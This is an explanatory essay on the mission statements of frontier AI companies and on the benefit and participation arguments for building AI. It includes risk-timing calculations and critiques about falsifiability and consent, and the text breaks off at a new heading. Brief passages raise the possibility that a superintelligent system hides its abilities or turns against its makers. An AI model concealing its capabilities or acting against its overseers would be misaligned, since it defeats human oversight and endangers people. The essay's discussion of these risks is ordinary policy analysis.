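# The mission-driven justification for building frontier AI, and the critique that it is hard to falsify

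## What AI developers say their work is for

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at a given time, and to the work of building them. Unlike a chess program, which does one thing, a single frontier model can write software, summarise a contract, discuss a blood test and draft a speech. The best-known products are ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Developers make such a model by training a neural network, a vast set of numbers that a computer adjusts a little at a time until the network scores well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Programmers do not write out its behaviour as instructions. Training at this scale takes so many specialised chips that few companies can pay for them.

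Most companies building frontier AI say they are working for the good of humanity. Some add that the technology could be catastrophic, and that this is a reason for them in particular to build it. A mission-driven justification is the claim that building frontier AI is right because it serves such a purpose. Critics argue that no outcome could show this claim to be wrong, and that it suits the companies' interests.

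### The developers and what they are trying to build

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. A nonprofit foundation now governs its for-profit arm, a public benefit corporation (a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests). Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also a public benefit corporation, and several of its founders had worked together on GPT-3, one of the first large language models. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, combines two older research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. DeepMind started in 2010 and became famous for a program that beat a world champion at Go.

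Elon Musk founded xAI, the maker of Grok, in 2023. It merged with his social network X, and his rocket company SpaceX then bought the combined company, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). It now operates as SpaceXAI. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Younger firms include Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of a hedge fund.

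The goal that most frontier AI developers name is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Tighter definitions differ, and OpenAI alone has published two. Its *About* page defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", while its Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that reasoned better than any scientist but did nothing until somebody gave it a task might well meet the first definition but would fail the second, because it isn't autonomous. The Charter's definition is also easier to check, at least roughly, since one can go through paid occupations and ask which of them machines do better, whereas applying the *About* page's definition requires first deciding what "smarter"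 means.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and wants governments to stop this work, uses a stricter definition than either. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. Aguirre uses "superintelligence" for AI far beyond that level, which could supplant whole companies or nations and not just individuals. Meta prefers the term "superintelligence", while Anthropic tends to write of "transformative AI", which people in the field use for AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, regardless of its test scores. Two developers who both promise that the arrival of advanced AI will go well may therefore be referring to different events.

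### The stated missions

A developer's mission is the purpose it publicly says it exists to serve. OpenAI's is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". An earlier version in its tax filings referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity"; *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) traces the removal of "safely". In its Charter, OpenAI says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", using the legal term for what a trustee owes. It would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else reach the same outcome. Taken at its word, the company is promising a result for the world rather than a product of its own, although it also holds that it must be at the cutting edge to have any influence on that result.

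Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the company wants its models to have, gives the company's mission as "to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". The aim is a safe transition, and the benefits come afterwards if the world avoids mistakes it can't undo. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on*, a page about the company, gives its legal purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This purpose explicitly includes developing AI, whereas a campaign group or a government inspectorate could pursue a safe transition without ever training a model. Anthropic also tells its staff that the mission is "the final arbiter in our decisions", although the mission's wording leaves much open to interpretation.

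Google DeepMind's mission statement is the briefest. Its careers page, *Finding humour in AI*, gives the mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" and adds that the company acts in the service of "society's needs and expectations". Building AI is again part of the mission, on the condition that it is done responsibly. Aguirre quotes an older and grander DeepMind formula, "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". The same idea remains in Google DeepMind's current description of its work as technology that could advance science and improve the lives of billions of people.

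Musk's AI company presents its purpose as gaining knowledge. In xAI's *Our Mission*, the aim was "to advance our collective understanding of the universe". By September 2026 the company still used the slogan "Understand the Universe", but the mission given in SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe* was the more modest one of making AI tools that help researchers with "solving complex challenges and developing new technologies". Musk's own statements have remained more ambitious. When he announced the merger with SpaceX, he described the joint mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe" (Fortune, 2026). The prospectus that SpaceX filed three months later for its stock-market listing includes the aim of extending "the light of consciousness to the stars" (Fortune, 2026). These aims differ in kind from OpenAI's, because people could come to understand the universe much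 better even if most of them were worse off. DeepSeek's stated aim of unravelling the mystery of AGI out of curiosity is closer to Musk's than to OpenAI's in this respect.

Meta pitches its work to individual customers. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a video covered by Fortune (2025) that the goal of the company's new laboratory was "personal superintelligence for everyone". He expanded on this in August 2026 in a 14-page letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, where he asks whether a few institutions will hold superintelligence or everybody will have it as a tool. He argues that concentrated control would leave everyone else worse off, and that the coming abundance "can be shared by everyone", as quoted in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Aguirre told Fortune (2026) that with this plan Meta had chosen a path of "human replacement and disempowerment". Safe Superintelligence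 set out to build safe superintelligence and nothing else.

None of these statements contains a date, a quantity or a measure. They also don't specify how to weigh some people's gains against other people's losses. Suppose AI made the average person much richer but put fifty million people permanently out of work. Google DeepMind's wording seems to allow that outcome to count as benefiting humanity. OpenAI's phrase "all of humanity" sets a much harder standard if taken literally, though nothing in the sentence requires a literal reading.

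### Mission, justification, motive and effect

Arguments about these companies often go wrong because people confuse mission, justification, motive and effect. The mission is the stated purpose of the work. A justification is an argument that the work is right, and its premises may be true or false. The motive is why people actually do the work, and the effect is what results from it.

A mission, a justification, a motive and an effect are different things, and any of them can be present without the others. Suppose a company that sells mosquito nets states its mission as "a world without malaria." Its directors may justify the business by arguing that cheap nets save more lives than anything else they could do with their money. The founder's motive may have been the good profit margins. If malaria falls in the districts where the company sells, and the nets were the cause, that is an effect.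 The company may state its mission without any argument behind it, and the argument for cheap nets may be sound even if nobody at the company has ever believed it. A founder may save thousands of children while caring only about money, or sell nets that fall apart despite caring only about the children. A competitor with no stated mission may do more against malaria than either founder.

Each of the four also needs its own kind of evidence. One can read a company's mission on its website. Judging a justification requires checking the premises and whether the conclusion follows from them. Motive is harder to judge because it requires evidence about particular people, such as what they wrote in private or what they gave up when the mission conflicted with making money. Judging the effect requires a comparison with what would have happened if the developer had not taken part, which nobody can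 observe directly.

AI companies differ in how much they argue for their missions. SpaceXAI states its mission with almost no argument, while Anthropic has published a long one. Meta's letter also makes an argument, and the reaction to it shows how quickly discussion can shift from a company's reasons to its motives. The trade publication PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the letter and none of "advertising", although advertising had brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter and pays for the computers the letter is about. PPC Land is right about what Zuckerberg left out, but Meta's source of income doesn't show why he wants to build superintelligence, let alone whether his case for distributing it widely is a bad one.

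Aguirre writes that developers cite grand visions such as curing all diseases, but "less charitably, what drives the race is power", since each participant believes that intelligence brings power and that it would be the best steward of that power. He also cites a financial motive, a share of the roughly $100 trillion that the world economy produces each year. He may be right, but these incentives would act on sincere and insincere people alike, so we can't tell from them which developers are sincere. A company's assurance that it cares about humanity has the same weakness, and deserves no more credit than his suspicion without evidence about the people concerned.

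Anthropic writes that commercial success is "central to our mission" because revenue pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. If so, Anthropic would launch profitable products whether it cared about the mission or about profit, and outsiders cannot infer its motive from those launches.

### Danger as a reason to build

Some AI developers come close to offering the danger of their technology as a reason for building it. Makers of other hazardous products, such as drug companies, disclose the risks but don't give them as the reason for making the product. Anthropic says AI might be "one of the most world-altering and potentially dangerous technologies in human ...", acknowledges that it is building the technology anyway, and calls this "a calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better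 to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

The reasoning is older than that document. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well and that the results "could be catastrophic". It argued that safety researchers need access to the largest models because some of the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level. The nearest parallel is perhaps a laboratory that grows a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine, though Anthropic also sells access to what it builds. Anthropic acknowledged that its expectation of very rapid progress might be wrong, and that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development", but it did not extend that admission to its decision to build the models.

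According to R&D World, Musk told an interviewer in December 2025, "I can either be a spectator or a participant but I can't stop it", and said that as a participant he could at least try to steer it. OpenAI worries in its Charter about a late race toward AGI that would leave no time for safety precautions. Aguirre notes that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all signed a public statement that advanced AI poses a risk of human extinction.

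It is not universal either. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* warns only that AI, "like all transformational technology", could have negative impacts if people develop it carelessly. According to Axios, Zuckerberg's letter compares AI to earlier inventions that frightened people and then left them richer and healthier. He worries most that a single company or government might control superintelligence. Even so, his reasoning partly resembles Anthropic's, in that he thinks the technology could arrive in a bad way and that Meta must build it to prevent that.

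### Two arguments and two charges

AI developers' missions rest on two main arguments. The argument from benefit is that frontier AI could cure diseases, speed up science and raise living standards more than any available alternative, so building it is right as long as the good outweighs the harm. The argument from participation is that less careful developers will build frontier AI anyway, so a careful developer should build it too, because being at the frontier lets it study the dangers and influence how the others behave.

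A person can accept either of these and reject the other. Someone who expects AI to do more harm than good might still want careful people among its builders, which is roughly the position Musk described to his interviewer. A person may also see no need to mention rivals if they expect enormous benefits.

Critics who call the justification hard to falsify mean that its defenders could reconcile it with almost anything that happens, so no realistic observation would count as showing it to be false. Critics who call it self-serving mean that developers believe or repeat it because it benefits them, not because the evidence supports it.

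Critics often object both that a claim is hard to falsify and that it serves the interests of the people who make it, but these are separate objections. Tobacco companies had strong financial reasons to deny that cigarettes cause cancer, yet their denial was testable, and researchers showed it was false. A hermit who believes that God will reward his poverty after death makes no money from that belief, though no observation in this life could refute it. A justification for building AI could be open to one of these objections, both or neither, and even if it is open to both, it could still be true.

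## The argument from benefits to humanity

Written out in full, the argument from benefit has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI will bring very large benefits.
2. Those benefits would not come as soon by any other means.
3. They will reach people widely.
4. They outweigh the harms and risks.
5. So building advanced AI is right.

The argument needs all four premises. A cancer cure that only millionaires could afford wouldn't benefit humanity in any ordinary sense. If medical researchers were going to find the cure next year anyway, nobody would have much reason to take a serious risk to get it this year.

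### Two forecasts from 2024

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, both published their visions of AI's benefits in the autumn of 2024. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is shorter and vaguer than Amodei's essay. He expects AI to act as a personal assistant, tailor children's schooling, help with health care and eventually, perhaps, make scientific discoveries by itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"*. He writes that superintelligence may arrive in "a few thousand days", though he allows that it might take longer. Three thousand days from the essay's publication would be December 2032, and five thousand would be the middle of 2038.

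Altman concedes that the story won't be entirely positive. But SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted his argument that "the upside is so tremendous" that people owe it to themselves and to the future to work out how to handle the risks. He says little else about how the benefits compare with the risks. *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (Axios, 2024) pointed out that he didn't try to answer the fear, common among experts, that a superintelligent system could turn against its makers.

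Amodei is much more specific in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). His main forecast is that in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives, AI could deliver the progress in biology and medicine that human scientists would otherwise make in 50 to 100 years. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work unsupervised for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or take much longer.

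Amodei bases his figure on the sources of progress in biology. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that these drive more than half of all progress. He thinks a much larger supply of talent would speed them up at least tenfold. The same few researchers keep making them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. And since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, researchers could pursue many at once. He stops short of predicting a hundredfold speed-up because cells grow at their own pace, animal experiments take months, and some experiments can't start until others have finished.

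The argument about late discoveries may be weaker than it looks. CRISPR seems obvious now, but nobody keeps a list of the ideas that looked as promising in 1990 and led nowhere. If there were thousands, a million tireless geniuses would still have to test many of them in cells and animals.

### The forecasts as predictions

Some of what Amodei expects is easy to check. He thinks we could see reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, cuts of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. Statisticians already count cancer deaths, so in principle they could tell whether he was right about those.

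Amodei's starting assumptions can also be checked. He writes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and that human science is therefore on track to eliminate most cancer this century. A steady 2% fall would cut death rates by about 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. The 95% cut he forecasts would take almost 150 years at that rate, which is beyond the top of his own range of 50 to 100 years of progress. The forecast could still be right, since medical progress need not be steady, but it depends on more than speeding up the existing trend.

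The starting date is harder to determine, because somebody has to decide that a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner "across most relevant fields", and people who disagree about that will set different deadlines. Amodei apparently doesn't expect much disagreement. He told a podcast that if this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" existed, "we would know it". The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the remark in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) and objects that a badly behaved superintelligence might well hide its abilities.

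Amodei also describes his essay as a picture of the world "if everything goes right", and expects his list to be wrong in its details. Such a conditional forecast gives only limited support to the argument from benefit, because it doesn't establish how likely the good outcome is. We need that probability to weigh the cures against the dangers.

### Why waiting might cost lives

A stronger form of the argument from benefit holds that if AI will save lives, people die every year we go without it, and anyone who wants to slow down is responsible for those deaths. The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he called it a form of murder to let people die when AI could have saved them.

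Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a far more careful case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom, a philosopher best known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, still warns of that risk. But he notes that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He therefore thinks building it should be compared to operating on a heart patient who might die during surgery but will die within months without it, rather than to playing Russian roulette, the common comparison.

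His simplest model asks whether launching superintelligence at once would raise or lower the life expectancy of people now alive. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and 1 divided by 0.0007 gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching then raises life expectancy if

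(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

and this holds for any *x* below about 97%.

The inequality compares only averages, so it doesn't show that a 97% chance of extinction is acceptable. It counts one life of 1,400 years as worth exactly 35 lives of 40 years, and most people don't value their lives that way. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. The result also depends on the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence extended people's remaining years from 40 to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

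Bostrom then replaces the choice between now and never with the question of how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. For most of the values he tries, the best delay is a few years at most. An early launch is favoured both when safety research is very fast, because the danger soon passes, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. This follows largely from a plausible assumption he built into the model, that safety research will go fastest once researchers have the real system in front of them.

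All of these models count only people who are already alive. In a 2003 paper on delay, Bostrom also counted future generations and concluded that even a very long delay could in theory be right if it made extinction less likely. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and warns that he has left out important factors. In a forum discussion of that paper, a reply that appears to be his says that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse counting only people who are already alive. Anyone who cites the paper as proof that delaying superintelligence kills people is therefore claiming more than Bostrom does.

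### A worked example

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows why calculations like this are so hard to settle. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year, and that a delay spent on safety research would lower the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people by one percentage point. The research would save 80 million lives in expectation (1% of 8 billion), while each year of delay would lose 6 million. The losses would equal the gain after a little over 13 years (80 ÷ 6), so the delay would save lives on balance only if researchers achieved the reduction sooner than that.

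The table shows how the break-even delay changes with the inputs, using three guesses for each. The largest guess for deaths prevented, 62 million a year, is roughly the number of people who now die each year.

| Deaths AI would prevent each year | Delay cuts the risk by 0.1 points | By 1 point | By 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |
| 6 million | 1.3 years | 13 years | 133 years |
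| 62 million | 7 weeks | 1.3 years | 13 years |

The answer ranges from seven weeks to eight centuries, depending on two inputs that nobody can measure. The number of deaths prevented is a guess about a technology that doesn't exist yet, and the reduction in risk is a guess about how much future research would lower the odds of an event that has never happened. Two people can therefore reason well from plausible numbers and recommend opposite policies.

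The calculation also assumes that AI will work as hoped. If it has only a 50% chance of preventing those 6 million deaths, a year of waiting loses 3 million expected lives and the break-even delay doubles to about 27 years. Counting future generations would make that delay much longer. But a pause might move the work to less scrupulous developers, one of many ways Bostrom thinks a pause could backfire.

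*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a similar model and finds that risks of around a few per cent might be "a rational gamble for humanity", but warns that any such estimate is very speculative. That is far below 97%, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Both calculations help us work out what a person would have to believe to favour speed, but they give us no independent reason to believe it.

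### Whether the benefits need general AI

The cures could be worth a great deal and still not require AGI. The best evidence so far that AI can transform biology comes from AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that only predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize. Amodei calls it a proof of principle, "albeit with a narrow tool in a narrow domain", but a sceptic could just as well take it as proof that narrow tools work.

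Amodei would reply that he imagines a "virtual biologist" that chooses the questions, designs the experiments, and directs robots or people to run them, rather than better software for analysing data. A narrow program speeds up only one step of the research. His reply is fair only if most of the delay comes from the thinking between steps, rather than from growing the cells and running the trials.

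Narrow tools also matter because every success that doesn't require superintelligence weakens the case for hurrying, as Bostrom acknowledges. Suppose we became confident that ordinary medicine, perhaps with help from specialised AI, would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. He thinks it might then make sense to delay superintelligence for 50 years, because most people now alive could expect to live to see it and safety researchers would have had half a century to work. But he doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, given how long trials take.

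In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as a goal. They describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse. One is that people who use the term believe they share a goal when they don't. Another is that vague goals make for bad science, because nobody can say which result would count against a claim. A third is that definitions of intelligence sound purely technical but contain judgements about which abilities are worth having. A fourth is that some goals win out through money or luck instead of merit, and here the paper cites OpenAI's definition of AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Elsewhere it mentions a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that would define AGI as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

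They call the fifth trap "generality debt". Researchers who promise a system that will do everything can put off deciding what it should do, for whom, and how anyone would test it. The last trap is exclusion, in which the few organisations that can afford the computers set the goals for a technology meant for everybody. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead, and to let more communities and disciplines help choose them. If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest "the support and benefit of human beings". This is very close to the purpose OpenAI and Google DeepMind state for themselves, but it doesn't assume that building AGI is the way to achieve it.

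Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that a better definition of AGI might be all the field needs, but they doubt that any definition could strip the term of its utopian and dystopian associations. Their argument doesn't show that general AI would do less good than narrow AI, but it does point to a comparison missing from Amodei's forecast. His baseline is what biologists would achieve over the coming decades if things carried on as usual, not what they would achieve with the money and talent now going into frontier AI.

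### Who would get the benefits

Both chief executives know that a cure benefits humanity only once it reaches people. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman warns that without enough infrastructure AI could become a cause of wars and "mostly a tool for rich people". He proposes making computing power cheap by building much more of it. He later made the same case with an example quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Aims to Make AI the New Internet*. He said that "maybe" 10 gigawatts of computing could cure cancer, or else give every student on earth a tutor, and that since nobody wants to choose between the two, "let's go build." This argument depends heavily on a result that Altman describes only as possible.

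Altman's best point about distribution, in remarks reported by Fortune (2025), is that for much of the developing world the alternative to a ChatGPT doctor is no doctor at all. An imperfect adviser may well be better than none, but a person with appendicitis still needs a surgeon, and a chatbot can't supply one.

Amodei is more cautious about distribution than about science. He is fairly hopeful about health, and guesses that perhaps half of the medical benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. He is less confident about incomes, because economies depend on institutions and habits that intelligence alone can't fix. He notes that income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with $75,000 in the United States. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in the developing world, which he says won't happen by default. He would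 call it "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the rich countries and did little for the poor ones.

Rich countries have their own distribution problem, because most people there live on wages. In March 2026 Altman discussed what happens to the balance between labour and capital when it becomes hard to outwork a computer chip, and admitted, "I don't think anyone knows what to do" (Fortune, 2026). The following month OpenAI published a 13-page paper proposing to rethink everything from taxes to the length of the working day. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics called the paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Legislatures, not OpenAI, would have to enact the proposals, so the premise that benefits will reach people widely depends on decisions that no AI company controls.

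### Who decides whether the risk is worth it

Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent." Bostrom's analogy treats the whole human population as a heart patient, but a heart patient signs a consent form, and nobody has asked humanity for its consent. Häggström doesn't demand that every person agree, which he accepts would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anybody builds superintelligence. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in Bostrom's tables in exchange for a very long life.

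Bostrom observes, however, that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should tend to prefer an earlier launch. Nobody has asked them either, and if a young and healthy majority voted for delay, they could die of diseases that an earlier launch might have cured. Still, we usually think it worse to expose people to a new danger without their permission than to develop a treatment slowly. For example, a drug company can't test a promising medicine on an entire town without consent, even if some residents are dying.

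Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. Curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's was among the top three hopes for AI for 48% of them, while 64% feared that people would lose their jobs to AI. The survey covered only one country, and hoping for a cure does not imply accepting the risks of developing AI to find one.

In practice, the developers weigh the benefits against the risks themselves. Anthropic, for example, writes its own risk reports and sets the thresholds in them. It recently changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" an attacker to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and it judges that its models don't meet the new version. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to oversee its public purpose, can demand an outside audit of the reports but has not done so, according to The Next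 Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The new threshold may well be more sensible, but the public has to take the company's word for it.

### The record so far

In August 2026 Amodei wrote on X that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world." He added that an advertisement claiming AI could cure cancer would only seem misleading to people, but "actually curing cancer" would work. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI 'to screw them over'*, which reported the post, agreed with him and noted that Anthropic's expanded work in biology had not yet produced results.

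Chief executives rarely say such things about their own companies, so the remark deserves some weight. It means that the case for very large benefits still rests on prediction rather than a record, though it doesn't refute the forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which allows 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI. Amodei also wasn't saying that AI has been useless, since a program can save its users hours every week without coming close to curing cancer.

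It also isn't clear what would count as delivering the benefits. Anthropic's legal purpose doesn't specify anything to measure, and neither did the original 2021 wording, "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found in the company's filings. Anthropic can therefore choose what to count. Even a sensible measure, such as the number of new drugs, would have to be compared with what chemists would have found without AI or by using a competitor's model.

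Early in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei explains why Anthropic talks more about risks than benefits. He writes that market forces are driving the technology forward and that many of its benefits seem inevitable unless the risks derail everything. If he is right, competitors would deliver those benefits even if Anthropic didn't exist, so the benefits alone can't justify Anthropic building frontier AI. The company would need to show that the benefits come sooner, spread further or arrive more safely because it takes part.

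## The argument that others would build it with less care

If competitors would deliver the same cures anyway, a developer can still claim that the world is safer with it among the builders. This is the argument from participation, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not this developer takes part.
2. This developer is more careful than those who would take its place.
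3. By taking part, it lowers the total risk.
4. So it should take part.

The claim about total risk needs its own support, because it doesn't follow from the other two premises. A careful developer might prevent an accident in its own laboratory but cause a worse one elsewhere by making everybody hurry. The conclusion also needs the moral assumption that lowering the total risk is enough to justify building something dangerous.

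Anthropic's "calculated bet" makes sense only if powerful AI is coming regardless. Later in Claude's constitution, the company admits that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It therefore defends its work as the best response to a bad situation, a more modest claim than saying the world should build frontier AI this way.

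### The founding of OpenAI

OpenAI's founders reasoned the same way before the company existed. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Tech Emails, an online archive, includes this email among those from Musk's lawsuit against Altman. A month later Altman proposed to "create the first general AI" and to treat safety as a "first-class requirement", and Musk agreed.

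The founders feared what Google would do with AI at least as much as they feared an accident. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and Musk wrote in February 2016 that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because he thought its philosophy was to have one mind rule the world. Another email in the archive, referring to DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, reads, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." A rival can therefore be "less careful" because it is more likely to lose control of its AI or because it is more likely to abuse it. A developer could be better than its rivals in one respect and worse in the other.

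Musk's message about DeepMind came in a discussion of salaries. He told Greg Brockman, another founder, to offer whatever it took, because OpenAI would either hire the best people in the world or get beaten. OpenAI was about ten weeks old, and its distrust of DeepMind was already a reason to compete harder.

OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of DeepMind. In 2021 a group of OpenAI researchers who had lost trust in its leaders left and founded Anthropic, which became a third competitor. Each group may have been right about the one before it, but the argument includes no criterion for when to stop founding companies.

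### How taking part could help

A careful developer could lower the risk most directly by building the decisive system, meaning the first AI powerful enough that its behaviour, or its owner's, largely determines how things turn out. Altman hoped for this in 2015. The plan works only if the careful developer finishes first and is still careful by then.

The developer could also do safety research that needs frontier models. In 2023, Anthropic said it expected some dangers to appear only near human level, and it gave three other reasons for thinking that smaller models aren't enough. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge between them. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow, since they want methods for future models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing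 evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

The history of one safety technique partly supports this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two samples of a system's behaviour and choose the better one, and the system learns to produce more of what they prefer. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others published the technique in 2017 after testing it on Atari games and simulated robots, which required nothing close to a frontier model. But Amodei wanted to apply it to human values, which a program that plays Atari can't discuss, so he helped OpenAI build larger language models. The technique later helped turn those models into chatbots that people would pay for. This work made AI both better behaved and more profitable, and it is hard to see how a developer could have achieved the first without the second.

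Needing to study frontier models is also different from needing to build them. A university or a government laboratory could do much of this research if developers gave it enough access. Anthropic's case for building frontier models is strongest where outsiders can't get that access, or where researchers need to change how a model is trained.

Finally, a careful developer could set an example that its rivals copy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". If a company promises not to release models above some level of capability until it has suitable safeguards, its rivals may make similar promises to avoid looking reckless to customers, regulators or the researchers they want to hire. Legislators may eventually turn the common practice into law. This could work even if the careful developer never builds the decisive system itself.

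However, one more strong competitor gives the others a reason to move faster, and developers in a hurry test less. Anthropic acknowledged this danger in 2023, when it wrote that it must make "every effort" to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It called the choice between doing too much frontier work and falling too far behind "a balancing act".

### When taking part lowers the risk

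Algebra makes the trade-off more precise. Let *q* be the chance that the careful developer builds the decisive system if it takes part. Let r_c be the risk of catastrophe if it builds that system, and r_o the risk if somebody else does. Let *s* be how much its example lowers the risk from its rivals, and let *a* be the risk that a faster race adds no matter who wins.

If the careful developer stays out, the risk is simply r_o. If it takes part, the risk is

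*q* × r_c + (1 − *q*) × (r_o − *s*) + *a*

Taking part lowers the risk only if this is less than r_o, which rearranges to

*a* < *q*(r_o − r_c) + (1 − *q*)*s*

The right-hand side is the sum of what the developer contributes by possibly winning the race and what it contributes by example when it loses. (Safety research that rivals adopt would also count towards *s*.) The extra danger from the race has to be smaller than that sum.

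Suppose, with invented numbers, that the careful developer has a 25% chance of building the decisive system, and that the risk is 10% if it does and 20% if a rival does. If its example doesn't affect its rivals, the developer can add up to 2.5 percentage points of risk by speeding up the race before its participation raises the total risk. This limit is its 25% chance of building the system multiplied by the 10-point difference in risk. If its example also lowers its rivals' risk by 2 points, the limit rises by 0.75 × 0.02, or 1.5 points, to 4 points.

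The next table changes one of these values at a time.

| Case | Limit on *a* if rivals ignore the example | Limit if the example cuts their risk by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 2.5 points | 4 points |
| Chance of winning is 50% | 5 points | 6 points |
| Chance of winning is 5% | 0.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Careful developer's own risk is 16% | 1 point | 2.5 points |

A developer with little chance of winning has to justify itself almost entirely by its influence on others. It can improve its chances only by competing harder, which probably raises *a* as well. Competition might also raise the careful developer's own risk, as in the last row, if it has to cut corners to keep up. A company therefore can't assume that becoming more successful makes its participation easier to justify.

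The comparison also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Anthropic divides the possibilities into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In an optimistic scenario, existing methods are nearly good enough, so r_c and r_o are both small and it hardly matters who wins. In a pessimistic one, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so both risks are close to 100% and a careful winner is little better than a careless one. The developer's care makes a large difference only in intermediate scenarios, where the problem is hard but solvable, and Anthropic expects its research to matter most there. In a pessimistic scenario, it says its role would be to gather evidence of the danger and warn others.

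Some critics believe we are in the pessimistic case. On *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a discussion page on the forum LessWrong, one participant asked what difference it would make whether OpenAI's AI or Anthropic's killed everyone. If the two risks are equal, the first term in the inequality is zero and the question is fair. But someone who puts them at 10% and 20% can easily answer it, so the two sides mostly disagree about how hard the technical problem is. Anthropic concedes that this may be difficult to find out in time, since the worst scenarios could look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist.

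### A model of the race

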